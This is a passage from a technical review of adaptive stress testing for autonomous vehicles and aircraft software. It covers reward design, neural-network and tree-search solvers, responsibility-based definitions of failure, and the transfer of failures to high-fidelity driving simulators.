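The flight management study led to a second public package, *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021). It offers tree search, deep reinforcement learning and the cross-entropy method, with random search as a baseline. In the thesis, Moss mentions research that used the package to look for failures in autonomous lunar rovers.

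Ritchie Lee and colleagues at NASA had already applied AST to trajectory planning for small drones in 2019. According to Moss and colleagues, that test simulated the aircraft in flight and used sensor noise as the disturbance, so the solver could follow the system's behaviour step by step.

Engineers from the flight management project then considered how AST might fit into the approval of aircraft software. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software*, Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues (2021) see AST's main strength as testing complex software at scale in simulated operating conditions.

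## A self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, extended AST from aircraft to cars. The group, which included Lee and Kochenderfer from the ACAS X tests, simulated a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing and searched for the most likely way it could hit someone. They also introduced a solver based on deep reinforcement learning and compared it with the tree search.

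Self-driving cars need to crash so rarely that road tests alone cannot establish their safety. As Koren notes in *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), some experts have proposed a standard of one crash per billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 46 years to cover that distance.

The researchers mainly wanted to compare the two solvers, so they chose a very simple scenario, a two-lane neighbourhood road with no other traffic. *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles* (2024) later criticised such tests for leaving out the complexity of real driving.

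### How the car decides when to brake

The system under test was a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for simulating how a driver follows the car ahead. It sets the car's acceleration to

$$a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}} .$$

In this equation, $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed and $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead. The target gap $s^*$ is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in $T$ seconds, and an allowance for $\Delta v$, the speed at which the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate. On an empty road the last term in the brackets disappears, and the car settles at its desired speed of 25 mph (11.2 metres a second).

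Koren and colleagues made the car treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as if they were a vehicle ahead. Since someone crossing the road barely moves along it, the car stops before the crossing. The team later released the simulator, and its documentation, AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.simulators.example_av_simulator package*, lists the settings. With these settings, a car at full speed brakes at about 5.3 m/s² for a person standing 35 m ahead, and at the limit of 9 m/s² for anyone closer than about 27 m.

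The car does not react to pedestrians until they are in the road. Suppose it is 35 m from the crossing and a pedestrian starts 4 m from the centre of its lane, walking at 1 m/s. If the lane is 3 m wide, the pedestrian enters it after 2.5 seconds, when the car is 7 m away. The car needs 7 m to stop at full braking, but the simulator counts a collision once the car and pedestrian are within 2.5 m lengthways and 1.4 m sideways. The car hits the pedestrian half a second later, at nearly 7 m/s. If it had reacted one second earlier, when the pedestrian was still a metre from the lane, it would have been 18 m away and could have stopped.

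At 1.4 m/s, the same pedestrian would enter the lane while the car was still 15 m away, leaving it enough room to stop.

### Controlling the pedestrian and the sensors

At each step, the solver chose six numbers for each pedestrian: acceleration along and across the road, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity in both directions. It could therefore cause a collision by moving the pedestrian, distorting the car's measurements, or both. The ACAS X tests had used noise-free sensors.

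The measurements go to an *alpha-beta tracker*, a simple filter that predicts the pedestrian's next position and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Here the tracker moved the predicted position 85% of the way to the measured one. If it predicts that a pedestrian is 2 m from the lane's centre and the sensor measures 1 m, the new estimate is 1.15 m. Most of the error in a single bad position reading therefore enters the position estimate. The tracker corrects velocity much less strongly, so the velocity estimate changes slowly.

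The disturbance model gave all six numbers a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so an average pedestrian keeps walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The variances were 0.1 for the measurement errors and for acceleration in one direction, and 0.01 for acceleration in the other. The researchers chose these values themselves, whereas the ACAS X tests of aircraft pairs used an encounter model built from radar data.

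Real pedestrians change speed much more readily than this model allows. To stop within a second from 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian has to slow down at 1.4 m/s² for ten steps of 0.1 seconds. Even with the larger variance, that deceleration is 4.4 standard deviations in every step, and the ten steps together lower the log-likelihood by 98. People often hesitate at the kerb, but such a sudden stop is extremely unlikely under the model. Koren and colleagues left a more realistic pedestrian model to future work.

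### A reward that ranks failures in the wrong order

The reward for the crossing was

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian}\\ -10{,}000-1{,}000\,d & \text{if the run ends without a collision}\\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, and $M$ is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how unusual a disturbance is. For a single number it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several independent numbers $x_i$ with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, it is

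$$M=\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}} .$$

For example, suppose a pedestrian accelerates by 0.3 m/s² in the direction with the larger variance, and the sensor misplaces the pedestrian by 0.6 m. The two terms are 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 and 0.36/0.1 = 3.6, so $M$ is the square root of 4.5, or about 2.1. In the direction with the smaller variance, the same acceleration would raise $M$ to about 3.5.

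The researchers used this distance as a stand-in for probability. For a normal distribution, the log-likelihood is a constant minus $M^2/2$, so the standard AST reward would subtract $M^2/2$ at each step. The researchers instead subtracted $\log(1+M)$ in their 2018 study and $M$ in their next one.

All three versions rank the values of a single disturbance in the same order of likelihood, but they can rank whole paths differently because their totals over the steps differ. The table applies them to three paths from the three-step example in the first section, where a failure requires two aircraft to close 200 ft, or eight standard deviations.

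| Gap closed in each step (ft) | Log-likelihood, −M²/2 | Next study, −M | 2018 study, −log(1 + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | −10.7 | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| 100, 50, 50 | −12.0 | −8.0 | −3.8 |
| 200, 0, 0 | −32.0 | −8.0 | −2.2 |

The 2018 reward reverses the order and ranks the single jump highest, although it is by far the least likely of the three paths. Subtracting $M$ gives all three paths the same reward. With either reward, even a perfect solver could return a failure that is far less likely than the most likely one.

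The 2018 reward also penalises large disturbances too little. The pedestrian who stops within a second loses only 17 points, compared with 98 under the true log-likelihood. But the reward penalises very small disturbances too much. The penalty for a disturbance of a tenth of a standard deviation is 0.095 instead of 0.005, which counts against a solver that leaves a little noise in every step.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer later recommended a step reward proportional to the log-probability, but their crossing example still used $M$. The AST Toolbox *Tutorial* kept the logarithmic version.

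### A neural network as the solver

The new solver was a neural network. At each step it took each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and produced a mean for every disturbance. The solver then drew the disturbances from normal distributions with these means. Training also adjusted the standard deviations, which did not depend on the network's input.

The network learned through *policy gradients*. After a batch of runs, the algorithm estimates the *advantage* of each disturbance, which is how much better the run went afterwards than it usually does from that state. It then changes the network's weights to make disturbances with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a disturbance $x$ with advantage $A$ moves the mean in proportion to

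$$A\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2} .$$

Suppose that in the aircraft example the network currently closes 20 ft per step on average. If it draws 45 ft and the run scores better than expected, the mean rises because $A$ and $x-\mu$ are both positive. The mean also rises if it draws −5 ft and the run scores worse than expected, because both are then negative. So the solver can learn from runs that do not fail, as long as some score better than others. The team used *trust region policy optimization*, which limits how much one update can change the network's output, so a misleading batch has less effect.

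As in the ACAS X tests, the tree search chose seeds, so a single seed set the movements and measurement errors of every pedestrian at once, which is 12 numbers for two pedestrians. If one seed in 50 moves the second pedestrian usefully and one in 50 leaves the first almost undisturbed, only one in 2,500 does both. The network has a separate mean for each number, so it can keep a good movement for one pedestrian while changing the other's. It can also bring measurement errors close to zero when they don't help.

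However, the network needed information about the simulator's state, so the simulator was no longer a black box.

### Checking the claim of under 1%

The study compared the solvers in three versions of the scenario. Two versions had a single pedestrian, who started 2 m from the centre of the car's lane in one and 4 m in the other. In the third, one pedestrian started 2 m away and another came from the opposite side, starting 5 m away. Koren and colleagues reported that the network needed less than 1% as many calls to the simulator's step function as the tree search did.

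| Starting position | Tree search, calls as published | Tree search, average per run | Network, calls | Network's share of published calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | 4.91 million | 0.8 million | 0.16% |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | 43% |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 16.1 million | 1 million | 0.06% |

The claim holds for the 2 m start and the two pedestrians, but not for the 4 m start, where the share is 43%.

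The published tree-search figures are also averages over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 to represent the calls needed for confidence in the result. The researchers did not multiply the network's figures, although its training also involves chance. Without the multiplication, the network needed about 16% as many calls as the tree search for the 2 m start and 6% as many for two pedestrians, but 43 times as many for the 4 m start.

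Even these figures measure different things. The tree-search figure counts calls until the first collision in a random rollout, while the network's figure counts calls until training settled on a solution. Counting only to the first collision would probably have given the network a lower figure.

The network also achieved better rewards.

| Starting position | Tree search | Tree search, ignoring noise | Network |
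|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Much of the difference came from small measurement errors that the tree search could not eliminate. The middle column shows the tree search's reward with those errors set to zero. Koren and colleagues only recalculated the reward, so the figures do not show whether the car would still have hit the pedestrian without the errors.

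For the 4 m start, the network's reward is so close to zero that the failure it found is more likely than the tree search's by any of the three measures. The other results are less clear, because a better reward does not always mean a more likely path. For the 2 m start, the descriptions of the paths support the network's path being more likely. The tree search made the pedestrian nearly stop and then turn sharply into the car, while the network found a smoother path with less acceleration.

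The test with two pedestrians showed the effect of tying them together. Only the second pedestrian was hit, so the reward was highest if the first walked on almost undisturbed. In the network's solution, the first pedestrian turned slightly and then held a steady course, but in the tree search's solution, the first pedestrian suddenly accelerated towards the far side of the road, which lowered the reward.

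### Who caused each collision

Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions from the 2 m start and in the test with two pedestrians. In both cases, the pedestrian who was hit had moved towards the car. These failures gave an engineer no reason to change the driving model, much like the ACAS X failures in which an aircraft suddenly dived at another.

The car was to blame for the collision from the 4 m start. The pedestrian walked across almost normally, but the car did not respond until the person was already in the road. The researchers suggested that the car should also take account of people who have not yet stepped off the kerb.

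The researchers already knew about this flaw and said they had not tried to build a safe driving model. The experiment therefore shows that the search can expose a known weakness, but not that it would find an unexpected one in a more capable car. It also reveals little about the sensors, because the best failures the network found involved hardly any measurement error.

The failure event included every collision, so the search returned collisions for which the car was not to blame. Koren and colleagues suggested counting only collisions for which the car was responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) later confirmed, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, that AST tends to find unavoidable failures, and they changed the reward to discourage them.

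### One network for many starting positions

The first network needed the simulator's state, which complex simulators may not provide, and had to be retrained for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) addressed both limitations in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* by using a *recurrent* neural network. This kind of network carries a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next and can use it as a memory.

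The new network took only its previous disturbance as input, and its hidden state carried information about earlier ones. This input was enough because the starting position and the disturbances determined everything that happened in the simulator. The tree search relies on the same fact when it replays a list of seeds. Since the network takes no input from the simulator during a run, it can produce the full list of disturbances in advance, which the AST Toolbox tutorial describes as useful for simulators that accept only a complete script.

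To cover many starting positions, the researchers added the starting position to the network's input and chose it at random for each training run. The car started 26 to 44 m from the crossing at 8.3 to 14 m/s. The pedestrian's position also varied, as did their walking speed, from 0 to 2 m/s. Similar starting positions often lead to similar failures, so the network could apply what it learned from one to others nearby.

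Five quantities described the starting conditions. Dividing each quantity into two ranges gives 32 combinations, dividing it into three gives 243, and dividing it into ten gives 100,000. Koren and Kochenderfer ran the other solvers from the centre of each of the 32 combinations. They tested the general network from the same 32 points, and also from random points within each combination, keeping the best result.

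| Solver | Collisions found, out of 32 | Average reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −192.9 | −145.8 |
| Original network, using the simulator's state | 29 | −229.8 | −139.4 |
| Recurrent network, trained separately for each start | 30 | −236.3 | −125.5 |
| General network, same 32 points | 25 | −148.5 | −98.9 |
| General network, best of random points | 32 | −133.9 | −91.7 |

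The separately trained recurrent networks found about as many collisions as the original network, so removing access to the simulator's state did little harm. Their best failure had a better reward than the original network's, although their average reward was slightly worse.

The fairest test of the general network starts it from the same 32 points as the other solvers. In that test it found better failures than they did, but it missed at least five collisions that the separately trained networks found. Its average may overstate its performance, because the averages appear to include only starts where a solver found a collision, and the general network may have missed the harder ones. Its perfect score of 32 came from trying several starts in each combination, while the other solvers had only one.

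The general network settled on a solution after about 100 training iterations, while the separate networks were still improving after 500. But those 500 iterations were split among 32 networks, so each got only about 16. The comparison supports training one network instead of many when computing time is limited, but it does not show that the general network would still be better if the separate networks were fully trained.

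### Training without the distance penalty

Neural-network solvers depend heavily on the miss distance. Without it, a network that has not yet found a collision learns only to disturb the pedestrian as little as possible, which may lead it away from failures.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested this at the same crossing. They first kept the distance penalty and started the pedestrian 4 m away, where a collision occurs even if the pedestrian's walk is not disturbed. The best possible reward was therefore zero, so they could check how close each solver came to it. The recurrent network did better than the tree search but was still well short of zero after 100 iterations.

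The researchers then removed the distance penalty and moved the pedestrian's start to 6 m. The network found no collision in 100 iterations, but the tree search did. When they halved the time step, doubling the number of steps to 100, the tree search also found none. Only *go-explore* still found collisions. This algorithm stores promising situations from earlier runs, returns to one and tries random disturbances from there.

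The missing penalty only partly explains the network's failure, because the new starting position also made a collision harder to cause. A test that changed only the penalty would show how much of the difficulty came from each.

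## Getting driving failures that are varied, explained and the car's own fault

At the pedestrian crossing, many of the collisions AST found were the pedestrian's fault. In 2019 Corso and colleagues put two cars and two pedestrians at the crossing and let a tree search return up to 25 failures. In all 25 that it returned, the leading car stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to the car.

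This is because the standard reward gives every collision the same event reward, so the solver gets no extra reward for finding one that the car could have avoided, or one of a different kind.

### Counting only collisions where the car broke a rule

Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to redefine failure. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the self-driving technology company Mobileye proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It is a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if every road user followed them. After a collision, the blame falls on whoever failed to respond as the rules require once the situation became dangerous.

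Danger depends on distance. For one vehicle following another, the minimum safe distance is

$$d=v_1\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_1+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_2^2}{2B},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_1$ is the speed of the rear vehicle, $v_2$ that of the front one, and $\rho$ the response time. The rear vehicle may accelerate at up to $a$ while its driver responds, and must then brake at a rate of at least $b$. The front vehicle can brake at up to $B$. The first three terms give the distance the rear vehicle needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front vehicle covers while stopping.

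In the two-car scenario, the rear car starts 17 m behind the front car and drives at 12.5 m/s, while the front car drives at 11.1 m/s. Corso and colleagues set $a$ at 0.98 m/s² and both braking rates at 6.86 m/s². With a response time of one second, the safe distance is 12.5 + 0.49 + 13.24 − 8.98 = 17.25 m, so the rear car starts slightly too close. With a response time of zero, the safe distance is 2.4 m. They chose zero because the simulated car reacts without delay, and warned that industrial users should choose such settings with care.

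Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when two road users are too close both lengthways and sideways. The car must then respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. If a pedestrian is already beside the car's path when the car comes within stopping distance, the car has to brake. But if the car is already within stopping distance when the pedestrian approaches from the side, it only has to avoid moving sideways towards the pedestrian, and may drive straight on. This rule nearly excuses the flaw from the earlier crossing tests, in which the car ignored people until they stepped into the road.

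In the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the RSS rules in more than a set share of the time steps. All other runs receive a fixed penalty and a term based on that share, which replaces the distance to the pedestrian. The idea is that a car that breaks the rules more often is closer to causing a collision. But the published formula has the wrong sign, so a run scores lower the more often the car breaks the rules. This would steer the solver away from bad driving. It is unclear whether the experiments used this version.

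The researchers trained one network with each reward in a one-pedestrian scenario and drew 1,000 runs from each network. With the standard reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, the car broke the rules in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise made the car fail to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. The best failures in the 2018 study had involved hardly any sensor error, so excluding the pedestrian's mistakes exposed a different weakness.

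The solver still loses reward for unlikely disturbances, measured by the same Mahalanobis distance as before. The method's main weakness is that it depends on one definition of blame. Mobileye itself expects countries to tune RSS differently, for instance by requiring larger gaps. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating driving tests, uses shorter distances because the RSS ones are deliberately cautious and flag many situations in which a car could still avoid a crash. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can blame a driver for departing from the rules even when this helps other road users.

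### Rewarding crashes that differ from earlier ones

Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures that differ from those the solver has already found. The program divides each path into the same number of segments and finds each one's centre. The dissimilarity of two paths is the average distance between matching centres. If two paths have four segments whose centres lie 0, 1, 2 and 3 m apart, their dissimilarity is 1.5 m. The bonus for a new failure is proportional to its average dissimilarity from the best failures so far.

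The table shows the results for two cars and two pedestrians, with the same number of search iterations for each reward.

| Type of failure | Standard reward | With dissimilarity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car comes too close to the front car | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to a problem with the driving. The other 15 were still the pedestrian's fault, because the bonus doesn't account for who is to blame. The researchers left combining the bonus with the RSS reward for later work.

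The step penalties still apply, but with the bonus an unlikely failure can outrank a more likely one if it is far enough from the failures already found. Distance is also a rough guide to whether two failures have different causes. The same braking fault can produce widely separated paths at different speeds, while two faults in different parts of the software can produce nearly the same path.

### Learning from people which situations are dangerous

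The likelihood term needs a probability for every disturbance, which is hard to supply in dense traffic. Suppose eight nearby cars can each change lane to the left or right, speed up, brake or carry on. That gives 5<sup>8</sup>, or 390,625, combinations at every step, and each driver's choice depends on what the others do.

In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced likelihood with a measure of danger, an approach they first presented in 2021. They tested a neural network that chose when a simulated car on a three-lane motorway should change lane, speed up or brake.

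They first tried to identify *critical states* from the network's estimates of the future reward each action would bring. A state counted as critical if the best action scored far above the average. Suppose the car has vehicles on both sides and a safe gap ahead. If carrying on scores 10 and the other four actions score −10, the best action is 16 above the average, so the state looks critical although nothing is wrong. Just before an unavoidable crash, all five actions may score −10, so the difference is zero and the state looks harmless.

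The researchers therefore asked people to label simulated states as dangerous or safe, and trained a second network on the labels. Its input was the car's action, the actions of the eight nearest vehicles, and the positions and speeds that the car observed. This was a *Bayesian* neural network, which can give a different answer each time it runs on the same state. The spread of its answers indicates how uncertain it is. The reward at each step before the end was

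$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu+\sigma^2 h,$$

where $\mu$ is the average predicted probability of danger, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the predictions, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The simpler score $h$, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, was meant to take over when the network was unsure. But the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so the network's judgement always keeps at least three quarters of the weight.

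The search still began in ordinary traffic, and the labels only changed which runs earned more reward. As written, the reward for a run without a collision was minus infinity, so the danger scores could rank collisions but could not guide the solver towards its first one. Each dangerous step added reward, so the solver could also score higher by prolonging the danger before the crash.

The search that used human labels found worse driving by the car under test. In one of two starting situations, the median share of time steps that RSS classed as unsafe was 32%, up from 21% in a search that used only the distance score. The reward based on the network's own estimates raised this share only slightly. Failures found with the human labels also had smaller gaps and higher speeds.

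The solver could choose any combination of actions for the surrounding cars without penalty, however improbable, so the failures are weak evidence of what real traffic would do. The researchers did not compare the method with a likelihood-based search. The labels also reflect the labellers' idea of danger, and the paper gives no details of their expertise. A new type of road would probably need new labels.

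### A readable rule in place of a single path

Even a likely crash that is the car's fault is recorded as a long list of numbers, and an engineer has to work out which of them mattered. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) instead searched for a short rule describing disturbances that make the car crash.

They wrote the rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. It combines comparisons such as "less than 500 ft" with "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually". For example, the requirement that two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision is

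$$\Box\,\neg(d_h<500 \,\land\, d_v<100),$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. The square means "always", ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and". A time range can follow the square, so that the statement has to hold only during the first second, for instance.

The search used genetic programming, as in the grouping of aircraft encounters, starting with 1,000 random rules and running for 30 generations.

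To score a rule, the program simulated several runs that obeyed it. It turned the rule into limits on the disturbances, because testing random runs until one obeyed the rule would take too long. The limits restricted as little as possible. For "brakes or signals", the program enforced only one of the two, chosen at random, and drew everything else from the disturbance model. Each run scored its likelihood if it crashed and zero otherwise. The rule's score was the average over its runs, which favours rules that often cause a crash and whose crashes are likely.

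The first tests involved a car turning left across the path of an oncoming car. Under the disturbance model, the oncoming car had a 0.1% chance per time step of accelerating hard, and the same chance of braking hard or switching its turn signal. The other tests used the pedestrian crossing. The baseline was importance sampling, which here meant drawing unusual disturbances more often than they occur under the disturbance model.

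| Situation | Rule | Crashes when following the rule | Crashes with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car turns ahead of a slow oncoming car | Oncoming car accelerates hard in the first two steps | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| Car waits for a fast oncoming car | Oncoming car signals or brakes hard in the first two steps | 16.4% | 0.2% |
| Pedestrian crossing, accurate sensors | Pedestrian accelerates by 0.019 m/s² along the road and −0.026 m/s² across it throughout | 100% | 13% |
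| Pedestrian crossing, noisy sensors | Pedestrian accelerates by −0.32 and −0.27 m/s², with a constant error of 0.26 m/s in the measured crossing speed | 100% | 8% |

In another left-turn test, the rule required only that the oncoming car switch on its turn signal at the start. That car then drove straight on, and 99.4% of such runs ended in a crash. An engineer can act on this result because it shows that the car being tested relies too much on turn signals.

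The rule about hard acceleration needs more interpretation. Two time steps at 3 m/s² last only 0.36 seconds and add about 1.1 m/s to the oncoming car's speed. This puts the car roughly 2 m further forward by the time of the crash, about two seconds into the run. The real weakness, which is missing from the rule, is that the self-driving car turns with very little room to spare.

The same is true of the crossing with accurate sensors. The accelerations are so small that after three seconds the pedestrian is only about 14 cm from where they would have been without them. So the rule describes the car hitting someone who crosses almost normally. This probably happens because the car reacts to pedestrians too late, but the rules can include only disturbances, not the car's decisions. This rule also fixes the accelerations at exact values, so it describes one walk instead of a range.

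Likelihood remains central to this search, but the published figures make the crashes look more common than they are. The paper gives crashes caused by hard acceleration a likelihood of 0.78, averaged over time steps that are mostly undisturbed. The whole path requires two events with a probability of 0.001 each, so its probability is below one in a million.

Each rule the method finds applies to only one starting situation, and the search can find only rules that its grammar can express. The goal was a description that guarantees a crash, but five in six of the runs that followed the rule for the fast oncoming car ended safely. Because all runs without a crash score zero, near misses cannot guide the search. The researchers did not test whether ordinary AST would have found crashes with a higher probability in the same computing time.

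### Would a careful driver have avoided it?

Recent work often assigns blame by comparison instead of by rules about distance. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replays each collision with the other vehicle's movements unchanged and a model of a careful, competent driver in place of the software under test. If the careful driver avoids the collision, the software is to blame. The idea comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

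Whether the software is to blame for a collision depends on which model of a careful driver is used. The software was at fault in 88.7% of the collisions under the fuzzy safety model that the regulation prescribes, 79.7% under a Japanese model and 97.1% under one based on RSS. It was at fault under all three models in 73.8% of the collisions and under none of them in 2.2%. Of the collisions generated by two earlier methods, STRIVE and SafeSim, 7.3% and 44.8% were the software's fault under the regulation's model.

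The model drivers can brake but cannot steer around an obstacle. This may be one reason the share fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, where vehicles often approach from the side. A driver who could swerve might have avoided more of those collisions, which would shift more of the blame to the software.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic to discard collisions in which the other car cut in or braked too close to the car under test, or hit it from behind. Its safe distance assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and is 10 m when both cars travel at 25 m/s. At the same speed, the RSS formula with a one-second response and the settings above gives 29 m. If a car cuts in 20 m ahead at that speed and a crash follows, the car behind is at fault under *Dynasto*'s rule, but the cut-in counts as unsafe under RSS.

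*Dynasto* also searches over starting positions and speeds, which produced 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. A program then grouped about 200 failures into roughly 12 types by the order of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking.

Simpler tests of blame can give odd results. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 m of free space beside it or enough clear road ahead to stop (about 11 m at 25 mph). A collision with a pedestrian who jumps out can therefore count as avoidable, because the road may well have been clear two seconds earlier, when the car had no reason to brake. The paper treats the measure as weak evidence. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, counts every contact with a vulnerable road user as the car's fault, including some that RSS would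 excuse.

### What has happened to likelihood

Most of these newer methods no longer score the probability of each disturbance. Xiao and colleagues start from a model trained on recorded traffic, but then reward the other vehicle for approaching and hitting the car, with no penalty for unlikely behaviour. The "collision-likelihood" term in *Dynasto* measures how close the cars are, not how probable their movements are.

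Other methods use likelihood as a limit or a starting point. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts the other vehicles to behaviour to which a traffic model assigns high probability, and excludes unavoidable collisions. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a scene from a traffic model and makes the smallest change that satisfies a temporal-logic rule. Here the rule is the input to the search, and a language model drafts it from a description such as a car cutting in.

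One method first plans an attacker's dangerous manoeuvre against a car that has not yet reacted, then looks for a safe response by the car. Planning both together can fail, because keeping the car safe also pushes the attacker away. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 common types of crash. Starting from realistic traffic makes the results more plausible, but even a small change to a common scene can be very unlikely, such as a slight swerve that drivers almost never make.

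*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) kept the log-likelihood reward and applied AST to a commercial self-driving truck's software. The solver controlled only the error in the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position. Direct sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the trained solver caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

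AST's failures were still repetitive, and they were not especially likely. Their average log-likelihood was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for a rival method that tries to sample the whole range of failures. The rival method caused collisions in only about 3% of its runs, but those collisions were more varied. AST scored poorly partly because its solver added sensor errors early in the run that did not contribute to the crash.

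To explain the failures, Warner and colleagues used *principal component analysis*, which finds the main patterns of variation in a large set of numbers. They reduced 300 AST failures to three typical patterns of sensor error. Each pattern caused collisions again when they replayed it, including in similar scenarios.

They also examined nine collisions from the rival method and judged four unavoidable, because at some point the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s². On average, though, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so the truck might have avoided those collisions too if it had braked earlier.

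## Detailed driving simulators and simulated sensors

The simulator in the pedestrian-crossing tests gives the car noisy measurements of each pedestrian's position and speed. A real car has to work these out from camera images or from lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. A *high-fidelity* simulator generates that sensor data, models the vehicle's motion in detail and runs the full driving software. It can expose failures that a simple simulator misses, such as the software not recognising a pedestrian in the rain, but it runs far more slowly.

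*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) connected AST to DriveSim, NVIDIA's high-fidelity driving simulator. A search of 4,060 steps took 10 hours, or about 8.9 seconds a step. At that speed, the 0.8 million steps that the neural-network solver needed for one pedestrian in 2018 would take 82 days. The tree search averaged 16.1 million steps for two pedestrians, which would take four and a half years. Running many copies of the simulator at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

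### Training backwards from a crash

Koren and colleagues first searched for a failure in a simulator that omits most of the detail and takes little compute, then adapted that failure to the detailed simulator. Replaying the same disturbances there is often not enough to reproduce a collision, because small differences between the simulators can prevent it. For example, if the car in the detailed simulator starts braking from 11.2 m/s a tenth of a second earlier, it stops 1.1 m shorter.

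They adapted the failure with the *backward algorithm*, which Salimans and Chen introduced in 2018 to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. Here the demonstration is the failure from the less detailed simulator. In a run of 50 steps, training starts 10 steps before the end, when the car and the pedestrian are one second from the collision, so the network only has to find disturbances for that last second. Once a batch of attempts contains a collision, the starting point moves back four steps, and this repeats until the network can cause a collision from the beginning of the run. The network can depart from the demonstration whenever other disturbances earn a higher reward, so it may end up with a more likely failure.

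In a simplified example, a random disturbance has an even chance at each step of keeping the run on course for a collision. A solver that starts at the beginning must stay on course for all 50 steps, which happens about once in 10<sup>15</sup> runs. A solver that works backwards starts with only the last 10 steps, and stays on course for all of them about once in 1,000 runs. It then adds four earlier steps at each of ten further stages. Each stage takes about 16 runs if the network has already learned the later steps, so the total is roughly 1,200 runs.

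Some failures are *spurious*: they occur only because the simpler simulator is inaccurate. The original algorithm trains at each starting point until the network does at least as well as the demonstration, which may never happen with a spurious failure. Koren and colleagues therefore limited the training at each point. If the network finds no collision within the limit, the starting point moves back anyway, because a start near the end of the run may leave too little time to change the outcome. After five such moves in a row, the program rejects the demonstration, and the tester can try another. Many rejections should come early, while the runs are still short and take little computing time.

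The rule could also reject a real failure that depends on something earlier in the run. The published trials all ended in a collision, so they do not show how well the rule separates real failures from spurious ones.

### Four ways a cheap simulator can differ

The researchers tested the method on the pedestrian crossing, using pairs of simulators that differed in one respect. In three of the four pairs, the pedestrian started at the edge of the street, 1.9 m from the centre of the car's lane, and the car was 55 m away. Without disturbances, the pedestrian would be about 3 m past the centre of the lane when the car arrived.

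The first simplified simulator used time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, so the researchers repeated each of its disturbances five times to match the steps of the detailed simulator. The second rounded every position and speed to one decimal place. The third turned off the tracker, the filter that smooths the car's measurements.

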